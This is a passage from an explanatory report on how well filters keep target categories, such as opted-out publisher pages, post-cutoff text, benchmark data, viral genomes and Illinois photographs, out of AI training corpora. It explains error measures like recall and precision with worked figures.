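# How reliably filters keep categories of data out of AI training corpora

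## What an exclusion filter does and how its errors are counted

A language model or an image generator learns from a training corpus, which is a large collection of text, images or other data. Most of that data goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and most of it comes from the public web. An exclusion filter is a procedure that keeps one kind of material, the target category, out of the corpus. Developers routinely filter out spam and pornography. Some also filter out narrower categories, such as pages whose publishers object to AI training, records about private individuals, or biological information that could help someone build a weapon.

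People cannot read billions of documents, so a filter relies on an attribute that a program can check, such as a web address, a keyword, a photograph's location tag, or a score from a classifier (a model trained to sort items into classes). The attribute rarely matches the category exactly, so the filter misses some target documents and removes some harmless ones.

### From crawl to corpus

The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes regular snapshots of the web, which many large text corpora use as their starting point. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), a two-week crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, so a hand-made list of individual pages would go out of date within weeks.

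Developers pool many snapshots and then discard most of the result. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each step. The team began with 104 snapshots holding 252.6 billion documents and extracted the readable text from the page markup. Rules that take little compute then dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and anything not in English. These rules removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

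Deduplication came next. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion, and deleting passages that recur across the collection left 9.7 billion. Classifiers sorted these into 24 topics, with 20 quality tiers in each. In the last step, mixing, the team decided how much to draw from each group and from other sources such as academic papers and code. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

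The effect of an exclusion filter depends partly on whether it runs before or after deduplication. The Olmo team applied its blocklist of addresses before deduplication. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another English web corpus, which was built in the reverse order. Exact deduplication reduced it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist then reduced it to 39.1 billion. If the same article appears on a blocked site and an unblocked one, running the blocklist first leaves the unblocked copy. When deduplication runs first, the article survives only if that step kept the unblocked copy.

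A target document that the filter misses may appear in training several times if its source is repeated to give it more weight in the data mix. The Olmo team repeated some sources in this way, up to a limit of roughly four to seven times, which increased its pool of computer code from 137 billion to 409 billion tokens.

### Before collection, after it, or during training

The earliest point at which a developer can filter data is in the crawler, before it fetches a page. Many websites have a robots.txt file in which the owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The Olmo team's crawler, which gathered 238 million academic PDFs, obeyed these files and did not bypass paywalls. Filtering this early keeps the developer from ever holding the excluded data, but the decision can rest only on the page's address and what the publisher has declared.

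After collection, a filter can use a document's content. The Olmo team wanted to remove PDFs with sensitive personal information, but found that the presence of personal information was a poor guide to which ones to remove. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. The team therefore used one language model to check the first page of each PDF for personal information and a second to identify the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. A set of rules combined the answers, and the procedure removed 4.9% of the PDFs. Because of the scale, the models read only the start of each document, so both checks would miss an identity number on page twelve.

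The third option leaves the document in the corpus and acts on single tokens during training. A language model trains by predicting each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model according to its errors. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two versions, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In loss masking, the model still receives the flagged tokens as context, but the training procedure ignores its errors on them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. When a harmless page contains one medical paragraph, a document filter must either drop the page or keep the paragraph. Token filtering avoids that choice. In Rathi and Radford's tests, it reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, while preserving more of the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field.

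### Category, attribute and harm

A rule names a category of data, a filter acts on an attribute, and the rule is usually meant to prevent some harm. A legal settlement about photographs shows how much the category, the attribute and the harm can differ, though they are easily confused.

Clearview AI runs a search engine for faces. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued the company under an Illinois privacy statute for collecting people's facial geometry without consent. In the *Settlement Agreement & Release* with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to screen out "Illinois-based photographs" to the best of its ability. The agreement turns this into a rule a program can apply, which is to filter photographs from search results if a geotag or other metadata places them in Illinois. Clearview's product is a search database, not a training corpus, but a developer who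 had to exclude one state's residents from a corpus would also need a rule that a program can apply.

The harm is that a person's face is put in a database without their agreement. If a friend photographs a Chicago resident in Florida, the resident suffers that harm, but the geotag filter lets the picture through. It also lets through a picture taken on a Chicago street if the location data was lost before the picture reached the web. Yet it removes a tourist's portrait taken in Springfield, Illinois. The settlement also provides an opt-out form, on which Illinois residents submit a photograph of themselves for Clearview to match. Matching faces tracks the harm much more closely than checking geotags, but the form protects only people who hear of it and are willing to send Clearview a picture.

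Measurement theory in the social sciences has terms for these steps. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply them to the evaluation of AI systems, and the terms also fit filters fairly well. They distinguish a background concept (the broad and often contested idea), a systematized concept (an explicit definition of it), an instrument (the procedure that produces measurements, such as a classifier) and the measurements themselves. Their main practical point is that whether the definition captures the concern is a separate question from whether the instrument follows the definition. Engineers can test the second by counting errors, but a good result doesn't show that the definition captures the concern, which lawyers and affected people can debate without reading any code.

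Errors at successive steps compound. If a tenth of the photographs of Illinois residents carried a usable location tag, a program that read every tag perfectly would still miss nine photographs in ten. Filters for hazardous subjects have a similar gap. Rathi and Radford wanted a model without medical ability but trained their classifier to recognise medical knowledge, and they note that some text may build the ability without containing the knowledge. A filter's error rate therefore depends on whether the labels used to measure it record the harm, the category, or only the attribute.

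### The error rates

Given labels that say which documents are targets, each document falls into one of four groups.

| | Filter removes it | Filter keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Target document | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Harmless document | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

With N for the total number of documents, the standard measures are:

- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / N, the share of the corpus that belongs to the target category.
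- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of target documents that the filter removes.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless documents that the filter removes.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removed documents that really are targets.
- Leakage = FN = N × prevalence × (1 − recall), the number of target documents left in the corpus.

A filter that uses a classifier also needs a threshold, the score above which it removes a document. Each threshold produces its own four counts, and so its own recall, precision and false-positive rate.

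### One billion documents

A filter with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still have low precision when the target documents are rare. Suppose a corpus contains one billion documents, the target category has a prevalence of 0.1%, and the filter has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter removes 980,000 of the one million target documents and leaves 20,000. It also removes 1% of the 999 million harmless documents, or 9.99 million. Of the 10.97 million documents removed, 980,000 are targets, so the precision is 8.9%.

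The cause is the low prevalence. Harmless documents outnumber targets by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them swamps the correct removals. In general:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

On a test set with equal numbers of target and harmless documents, the same filter would have a precision of 99%, so a precision figure means little unless the prevalence is also given. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a list of 6,178 technical terms to find text related to biological threats, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. On a test set in which 36% of the documents were targets, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. It flagged 8.42% of their pretraining corpus of 410 million documents. The true prevalence in that corpus is unknown, but if it were 0.1%, precision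 could not exceed about 1.2%.

The false-positive rate does not transfer well from a test set to a full corpus either. The test-set figures of O'Brien and colleagues imply a rate of about 69%, but the rate on the full corpus cannot be much above 8%. The harmless test documents were mostly scientific papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages that the list had already flagged, so they were unusually easy to confuse with targets. Recall does not depend on the harmless documents, but it is the hardest rate to establish on a real corpus because no one knows which targets the filter missed.

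### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold removes more documents of both kinds. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) explain in *A Review of the F-Measure* that recall can then only rise or stay the same. Precision can move either way, but it generally falls when targets are rare. A filter that removes everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence. The table continues the one-billion-document example. Its second row is the case above, and the rates in the other rows are invented but follow the usual pattern. The last column, F1, is a common average of precision and recall.

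| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Targets left | Harmless documents lost | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.5% | 5% | 5,000 | 49,950,000 | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| Low | 98% | 1% | 20,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.9% | 0.16 |
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 200,000 | 499,500 | 61.6% | 0.70 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.001% | 500,000 | 9,990 | 98.0% | 0.66 |

At the very high threshold, almost every removal is correct, but half a million target documents stay in the corpus. Precision covers only the documents the filter removed, and it shows how many of them were harmless. At 8.9% precision, the filter removes about ten harmless documents for every target. Protection depends on the targets left in the corpus, and only recall accounts for those. A developer who reports that reviewers found only genuine targets in a sample of removed documents has shown high precision, but not how many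 targets the filter missed.

Low precision may be tolerable. The ten million harmless documents in the example are 1% of the corpus, and a pipeline like Olmo's discards far more than that for low quality. Which harmless documents the filter removes matters more than how many, because false positives tend to be about subjects close to the target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic, and found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt the model's ability in ordinary chemistry and biology.

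Developers therefore choose different thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter to limit misses, and set the threshold of a second-stage classifier at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939. The two thresholds can't be used to compare how strict the filters were, because each classifier distributes its scores differently. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They found that even an inaccurate classifier can make an effective filter if the threshold is low and the model is large enough to learn the wanted material from what remains, though heavier filtering lowered performance in all areas.

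### Why F1 hides leakage

Papers on classifiers often report a single score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula gives equal weight to a missed target and a lost harmless document, but the two are seldom equally bad for an exclusion filter. In the table above, F1 is highest at the setting that leaves 200,000 target documents in the corpus and far lower at the setting that leaves 20,000.

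Christen and colleagues give an example with 1,000 objects, of which 300 are targets. One classifier has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, and misses 105 targets. Another has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, and misses 20. Both have an F1 of 0.769. Christen and colleagues also show that F1 equals an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall in which the weight on recall is precision / (precision + recall). The higher recall is relative to precision, the less it counts. For the filter in the one-billion-document example, recall gets about 8% of the weight. A variant of the score lets the user give recall more importance by a chosen factor, but its effective weights also shift with the results. Christen and colleagues advise always reporting precision and recall alongside the score.

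F1 also depends on prevalence. The example filter scores 0.16 on the corpus and would score 0.98 on an evenly split test set. Among the classifiers Chen and colleagues compared, the best had an F1 of 0.96, measured on synthetic documents that language models had written for the test. When they added this classifier as a second step to their actual filter, the trained model's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents.

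## Filtering by labels that publishers and datasets supply

Data is easiest to filter when someone has already labelled it. A filter can exclude an item based on a website's crawling rules, a dataset's licence, a book's date or a genome's species name, without examining the item's content. Matching a label is simple, so most errors come from the labels themselves. A label may be missing or wrong, the owner may add it only after the developer has collected the data, or someone may copy the content elsewhere without it.

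| Label | Who writes it | What the filter does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and other opt-out signals | The website's owner | Drops pages from sites that bar AI crawlers | The owner opts out after the crawl, or copies sit on other sites |
| Licence tag | The author, or whoever uploaded the dataset | Keeps only data under permitted licences | The tag is missing or wrong |
| Domain blocklist | The developer or a third party | Drops every page from a listed domain | The list is incomplete, or the domain belongs to a hosting service |
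| Date | A librarian or cataloguer | Drops works from after a cutoff | The date does not cover later volumes, notes or prefaces |
| Canary string | The author of a test for AI models | Drops every document that contains the string | Developers do not search for it, or copies omit it |
| Species label | Researchers and database curators | Drops sequences from chosen organisms | The sequence has no reliable label |

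### Crawling rules

Website owners address the rules in a robots.txt file to crawlers by name. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, and Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot. To block both, an owner has to name each one or write a general rule that also blocks search engines.

Few website owners had written rules against AI crawlers before 2023. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, tracked the change in several large web corpora. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that by April 2024 the new restrictions covered 5 to 7% of the tokens in three of the main corpora. The share was more than a quarter among the most actively maintained sites, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent protocol.

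In November 2026, sites that blocked crawlers were still a minority. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covered 10,000 top-ranked websites and retrieved a robots.txt file from 6,368 of them. Of these, 17.8% blocked CCBot and 16.8% blocked GPTBot. AnswerIndex had first published 26.1% and 25.2%, because it counted another 715 sites, whose servers denied access to the file, as blocking every crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, however, a crawler that is denied the file may treat the site as unrestricted, even though some of those 715 sites probably refuse automated visitors on purpose.

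The absence of a rule is weak evidence that a site's owner agrees to training. *terms.txt* cites the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. Owners do seem to distinguish between training and search when a company runs a separate crawler for each. In AnswerIndex's census, only 6.7% of sites blocked OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler.

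Evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reviews one study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, with some violations due to spoofing (a program using another crawler's name), and another that found that major AI crawlers generally comply. Both findings can be true if large companies mostly comply and smaller or disguised operators do not.

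A company may also exempt some of its own bots from robots.txt. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT was reaching sites that had disallowed it, and that OpenAI's documentation allows for this. The bot fetches pages to answer users, so the finding doesn't establish that disallowed pages entered a training corpus. It does mean that site owners can't rely on robots.txt to block every AI system.

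### Opt-outs that come after the crawl

Common Crawl applies the robots.txt file in force when it crawls. Its archive reaches back to 2008, so a newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have sixteen years of articles in older snapshots. A developer who relies on Common Crawl's compliance may therefore train on articles that the newspaper now closes to AI crawlers.

Fan and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl, using robots.txt rules newer than the pages. They checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 and dropped documents from sites that barred the AI crawlers on the researchers' list. This removed 8% of the corpus's tokens. The sites that lost the most documents were mainly news, science and health publishers.

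The developers of a Swiss open model used the same approach in a working system. *Apertus* (2025) describes how they filtered two large web corpora, one English and one multilingual, to remove material from sites that had opted out of popular AI crawlers. English lost more tokens than the other languages. The report on the model's successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), keeps the rule that when a page's owner opts out, the developers also exclude copies of that page from earlier crawls. This shortens the delay to the time between the developers' last check and the start of training, but an owner who opts out after that check is still too late.

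Retroactive filtering also needs a record of each site's rules, and many sites have no such record. The Apertus team considered two ways to filter MINT-1T, a public dataset of documents with images. Keeping only domains that appear in the team's database of robots.txt files would have discarded roughly 96% of the dataset. The team's rule for text, which drops only domains with a known opt-out, removes roughly 2%. Whether more than nine tenths of the dataset is kept therefore depends on how the developer treats domains with no record. If even a small fraction of those domains' owners object, the opt-out rule could miss more data than it removes.

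### Removal requests to Common Crawl

Publishers can also ask Common Crawl to delete what it has already collected. The New York Times did so in July 2023, and in its lawsuit against OpenAI it counted at least 16 million unique records of its content in the archive. That November, a Times spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied.

Two years later, in November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that many Times articles were still in Common Crawl's archive. The same spokesperson then said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most Times content and was still working on the rest, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The Atlantic also found material from Danish publishers whose removal request Common Crawl had confirmed, according to Press Gazette.

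Common Crawl denied that it had lied to publishers. It says it answers removal requests promptly and starts a removal process, but cannot simply edit a published file because its archive format is designed not to change. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, told MediaPost that Common Crawl was failing to honour requests to remove content it had already taken. Press Gazette reported that in 2026 lawyers for DCN, a group of US publishers, were examining whether Common Crawl's statements to publishers had been misleading.

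The two sides disagree more about Common Crawl's honesty than about the state of the archive. Even by the Times's 2025 account, removal was incomplete more than two years after the request. Deleting the articles from the archive also would not remove them from a snapshot that a developer downloaded in 2022, or from the corpora that other people built from it.

In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, partly because many users of its data did not know about the requests. Search Engine Journal notes that the registry includes the Associated Press, the BBC and a News/Media Alliance submission covering hundreds of domains. The registry protects these publishers only if each developer checks it and applies it to old snapshots as well as new ones.

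### Copies that lose the label

A robots.txt file covers one website. When another site republishes an article, the new host's file applies to that copy, and the original owner's objection no longer affects whether the filter removes it.

Fan and colleagues searched their corpus for runs of 50 consecutive tokens that also occurred in documents from three sites that had opted out. They compared the share of documents with a match before and after the filter removed the opted-out sites.

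| Source of the matching text | Before filtering | After filtering | Fall in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

The filter worked as designed, but most of the matches survived it. Not all of these were leaks. In a sample the researchers read, many of the remaining New York Times matches were republished content. The Medical Xpress matches were texts that Medical Xpress had taken from elsewhere, so the surviving copy could be the original. The Stack Exchange matches were mainly references to other websites. The test also misses reworded copies because it requires 50 identical tokens in a row.

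A training experiment suggests that the text left after filtering can make up for the text removed. Fan and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the model trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8%. The researchers then also removed every page from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. A model trained on the remaining text averaged 42.6%, and scores did not fall even on questions about current affairs and political claims, where news articles should help most. The researchers attribute this to republished articles and to other sources that carry the same facts.

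This evidence is weak because the models were small. All three scored about 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, so they had little knowledge to lose. The rest of the web also didn't replace everything the filter removed. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on claims falsified to mislead it, and excluding major biomedical publishers lowered performance on medical questions. The filter still helps publishers who object to copying, because it reduces verbatim memorisation, as Fan and colleagues also found. It helps much less when a developer wants a model not to know something, because the same fact can appear in articles that aren't copies of the excluded ones.

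### Licence tags and lists of domains

A licence tag records the terms on which an author allows others to use a work, and developers can filter on it directly. The Apertus team, for example, leaves out datasets whose licences forbid commercial use, restrict use to research, or require derived works to carry the same licence. DeepMind filtered the code used to train its AlphaCode system by the licence of each GitHub project.

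Licence tags on datasets can be unreliable because the uploader often did not write the text, and a collection assembled from twenty sources may carry a single tag. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the licences it found with the tags on popular hosting sites. It reported omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. The hosting sites have changed since, so the rates may be different now. At the reported rates, a filter that requires a permissive tag would discard most of the usable datasets, and one that removes only datasets with restrictive tags would keep most of the restricted ones.

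Domain blocklists shift the labelling to the developer or to whoever maintains the list. One example is the Olmo team's list of spam and adult sites. Fan and colleagues used an existing list of 1,158 news publishers because a complete one is hard to compile, and they describe it as a reasonable proxy for the news sites on the web. A local paper missing from the list stays in the corpus, and nothing alerts the developer to the omission.

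A domain can also point to someone other than the content's owner. Many image datasets give only the address of the hosting service, which may hold pictures from millions of owners. For these datasets, *Apertus 1.5* records that filtering by domain-level opt-outs is not technically available, rather than treating the host as the owner. This leaves the images unfiltered for those opt-outs but avoids a false record of compliance.

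### Dates as a test of leakage

Some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen year, to study historical language or to test whether a model can predict events it hasn't read about. These models also provide an unusually clear test of filtering, because any text written after the cutoff plainly belongs to the category being filtered out. If a model with a 1913 cutoff describes the founding of a state in 1918, its training data almost certainly included later text.

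*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) calls pretraining on dated books "the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism", but larger models soon gave reason to doubt this.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text with a cutoff at the end of 1930. Before training, they used a classifier to screen the documents for anachronistic word sequences. An earlier, smaller version still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger one contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say post-1930 text can get in through modern documents with faulty dates and through old documents to which an editor later added an introduction or footnotes.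 They also found that modern AI systems tend to insert modern facts when transcribing scanned pages. They used modern models to train Talkie for conversation, which may account for some of its modern manner, but they attribute the information about Roosevelt to imperfect filtering of the corpus.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the leakage. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text that the catalogues date to between 1700 and 1913. The researchers asked it and several similar models about 1,744 historical events, and a modern model graded the answers. A strict pass required the right year and a correct detail not in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the detail.

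| Model and cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The figures are for the conversational version of Talkie and the version of TypewriterLM with the highest strict score. The low rates for later events, roughly one event in 1,168 for TypewriterLM under the strict criterion, can hide a good deal of leakage because they depend on how much the model recalls as well as on what the filter missed. TypewriterLM could answer only 6.2% of the questions about events that its corpus was free to cover, so it would fail most questions about leaked events too. Talkie's strict rate rounds to zero, although its developers had already found knowledge of the post-war order in the model.

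Luo and colleagues identified catalogue dates as one cause of the leaks. Nearly 98% of their corpus came from a collection of scanned books from Harvard's libraries. For a single book, the main date in the catalogue is the year of printing, but for a journal or an annual report it may be the year the series began. The filter read these dates correctly but still admitted volumes from long after 1913. TypewriterLM's answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The researchers could not trace a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

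Filtering by date is even less reliable when catalogues give no year. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model on Chinese text written before 1840, using collections that identify a book at best by its dynasty. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty, because his surname and the dynasty share a character. A search for eight late names and terms flagged 327 of 11,980 files, 22 of which contained enough of them, for their length, to be late works throughout. When given the list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the finished model began to write the next one. The filter also lost much of the text it should have kept. Only about 1.5% of the corpus came from the Qing dynasty, which had ruled since 1644.

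Liu rebuilt the corpus. A modern language model classified 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and first 160 characters, and further rules deleted paragraphs with late reign names, publishers' names or the names of modern scholars. A repeat search for the same markers then found almost nothing, which, as Liu points out, confirms only that the rules ran. A search for different markers turned up:

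- at least four whole books that someone apparently composed after 1840;
- fourteen dates from the 1840s, in prefaces to eleven books, because the deletion rules began with the reign that started in 1851;
- 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924 in a single medical classic;
- fifteen Japanese editors' notes from between 1841 and 1928.

The four late books make up 0.05% of the corpus, and Liu has no total for the rest. None of the tests on the finished model revealed any of this material. The model predicted accounts of events after 1840 less well than accounts of earlier ones, as it should, but that test reflects broad coverage of a period and would not detect a few stray pages.

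Liu also cites an independent case, a small model whose training data was meant to end at 1424. Its author later found that 19% of the documents contained editorial additions from the eighteenth century. In both Chinese and English corpora, the date label usually refers to the original work, but the file also includes text added later. For example, one historical model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

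### Canary strings

Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. If the tasks and answers appear in the training corpus, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. In 2022 BIG-bench, a large collection of such tasks, added a canary string to its files. Developers were meant to drop every document that contained this unique sequence of hexadecimal characters. Many later benchmarks included the same string so that one search would find them all.

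The canary string gives outsiders a rare way to check a filter. Nobody could guess the string, so a model that reproduces it must have been trained on text containing it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce it, as could two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro produces the string reliably and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

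The model's reproduction of the string shows that the developer's filter did not remove every document containing it. The model may still not have been trained on any BIG-bench tasks, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about AI testing.

Google deliberately does not filter on canary strings. Dave Orr of Google confirmed this and said the company uses other methods to find benchmark data. A commenter on *reasons to care about canary strings* with direct knowledge of Gemini explained that Google searches for the text of benchmark questions, with or without a canary string. This catches a question that someone has pasted into a forum without the string, which a canary filter would miss. The post's author considers Google's method weaker because it can miss documents that contain a canary string but do not quote any question it searches for. The commenter thinks Google's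 method is stronger, but would use both. There is a good case for using both, since they miss different documents and searching for a fixed string takes very little compute.

The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to account for because Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters on canary strings. The post doesn't explain how the string got through.

### Species labels in genetic databases

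Genetic data is better labeled than most web data. Researchers deposit sequences in a few curated databases, which label each sequence with its organism in a machine-readable form. Developers usually download directly from those databases, and few copies circulate without their labels.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues relied on such records for a safety measure in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns to predict DNA as a language model predicts text. Its larger version trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The team kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, so that the public model would not help anyone design a dangerous virus.

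The team checked the effect on the model in three ways. Evo 2 predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly (it had high perplexity on them). Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the altered proteins work, although it was competitive with the best specialised models on bacterial and human proteins. When testers tried to make it generate viral proteins, the results were effectively random.

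These results measure the ability that the filter was meant to prevent, so they are more useful for safety than a count of deleted files, but they do not give the filter's recall. The training data also included 854 billion letters of metagenomic sequence, which comes from mixed samples such as seawater and animal guts and is not neatly sorted by species. Some viral fragments may well have remained, but too few, or too scattered, to give the model a measurable ability. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* later found that further training can restore some of what the exclusion removed.

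## Filtering by place, using IP addresses, domains and geotags

Privacy laws protect people in a particular territory, so a developer may have to leave out data about the residents of one state or country. Nobody labels web pages and photographs with the home addresses of the people in them, so a filter has to estimate where those people live from the location of something else, such as the computer that stores the page or the spot where someone took the picture.

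### What each signal locates

| Signal | What it locates | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Server's IP address | The machine that delivered the page | A school in Peoria, Illinois, keeps its website on a server in Virginia |
| Country domain, such as .ca | The country whose registry issued the web address | A Californian company uses .ai, which belongs to Anguilla |
| Geotag | The camera, at the moment of the picture | A visitor poses at a conference in Chicago |
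| Place name in the web address | Whatever the website's owner was naming | A London theatre has a page on the musical *Chicago* |
| Language of the page | A community of readers | A page in French comes from Quebec, France or Senegal |
| Account's country | The account holder | A user in Boston writes about a cousin in Dublin |

An IP address is the number that identifies a device on the internet. Geolocation services match blocks of these numbers to places, and a filter can look up the address from which the crawler received a page, but at best this locates the server. Many website owners rent space in a distant data centre or use a content-delivery network, a company that keeps copies of a site in many places and serves each visitor from a nearby one. A crawler in Virginia may then receive an Illinois newspaper from a machine in Virginia, and a crawler in Chicago may receive a Brazilian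 newspaper from a machine in Chicago. In such cases, the location the filter finds depends on where the developer runs the crawler.

A geotag is the coordinates that a phone or camera writes into an image file. It is the most precise of the six signals, but it gives only the camera's position when the picture was taken, and editing, screenshotting or uploading the picture can remove it.

Country domains and languages identify place much less precisely. Neither can separate one American state from another, and a .com address doesn't indicate a country. Language works fairly well where a language and a territory nearly coincide, as with Icelandic and Iceland, but it can't distinguish British Columbia from Illinois, since both are mainly English-speaking.

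### Clearview's Illinois filter

Clearview AI, the face-search company from the settlement described earlier, has tried to filter by place on a very large scale. Its software collects pictures of faces from public websites, including YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, and turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers representing its measurements. When a client uploads a photograph, the software finds stored pictures with matching vectors and returns them with links to their sources. This process doesn't require a location, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), called the technology "completely indifferent to location".

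Clearview added a filter in 2020. An Illinois resident, David Mutnick, had sued under the state's biometric privacy law, which requires a company to get written consent before it scans someone's face. Mutnick asked the federal court in Chicago to make Clearview stop collecting Illinois residents' data and destroy what it held. Clearview replied that it had already changed its practices. The Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Order P21-08* quotes the court filing, which lists these measures:

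- **Photographs already in the database:** Clearview blocked clients from searching those geolocated in Illinois.
- **New photographs:** it would create no vector for an image whose metadata (the descriptive data attached to a file) associated it with Illinois. Clearview called this a "geofence".
- **Servers:** it would create no vector for an image on a server with an Illinois IP address.
- **Web addresses:** it would create no vector for an image from a site whose address contained a keyword such as "Chicago" or "Illinois".
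- **Searches:** if a client uploaded a photograph with Illinois metadata, the software would not run the search.
- **Opt-out:** people could ask Clearview to exclude their photographs.

The geofence is weak because many social media platforms strip the metadata from photographs that users post, as Biometric Update's *Private and Illinois entities blocked from Clearview AI facial biometrics* noted that May, without giving a figure. Social media was one of Clearview's main sources, so the geotag check would often have had no location data to use. The British Columbia court wrote that Clearview stores the page's title, its link and a description with each face. Any of these might name a place, but they don't give coordinates. The server check has a similar problem with large platforms, because the server's address doesn't show which user posted the picture.

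Mutnick's lawyers said the changes fell short of the injunction they wanted and would not protect the state's residents from harm to their privacy.

The 2022 settlement with the ACLU made the filter a legal duty, but a fairly weak one. It requires Clearview to keep the filter running for five years, to the best of its ability. Its specific terms cover only geotags and other location metadata, not the checks on servers and web addresses. Clearview must keep the filtered photographs out of search results and, for the five years, may not access or use them except for litigation. Clearview may still be running the broader 2020 version, since the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* describes the duty as continuing "current measures to attempt to filter" Illinois photographs. The agreement sets no error rate and does not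 require Clearview to test the filter. According to the ACLU, the judge signed the consent order on 11 May 2022, so the duty ends in May 2027.

### A worked example with assumed figures

Three weak signals do not add up to a strong one. Suppose that 5% of the online photographs of a state's residents keep a geotag from that state, 2% sit on servers with in-state IP addresses, and 10% have a telling word in the web address. These figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. If the signals occur independently, the filter misses a photograph only when all three are absent:

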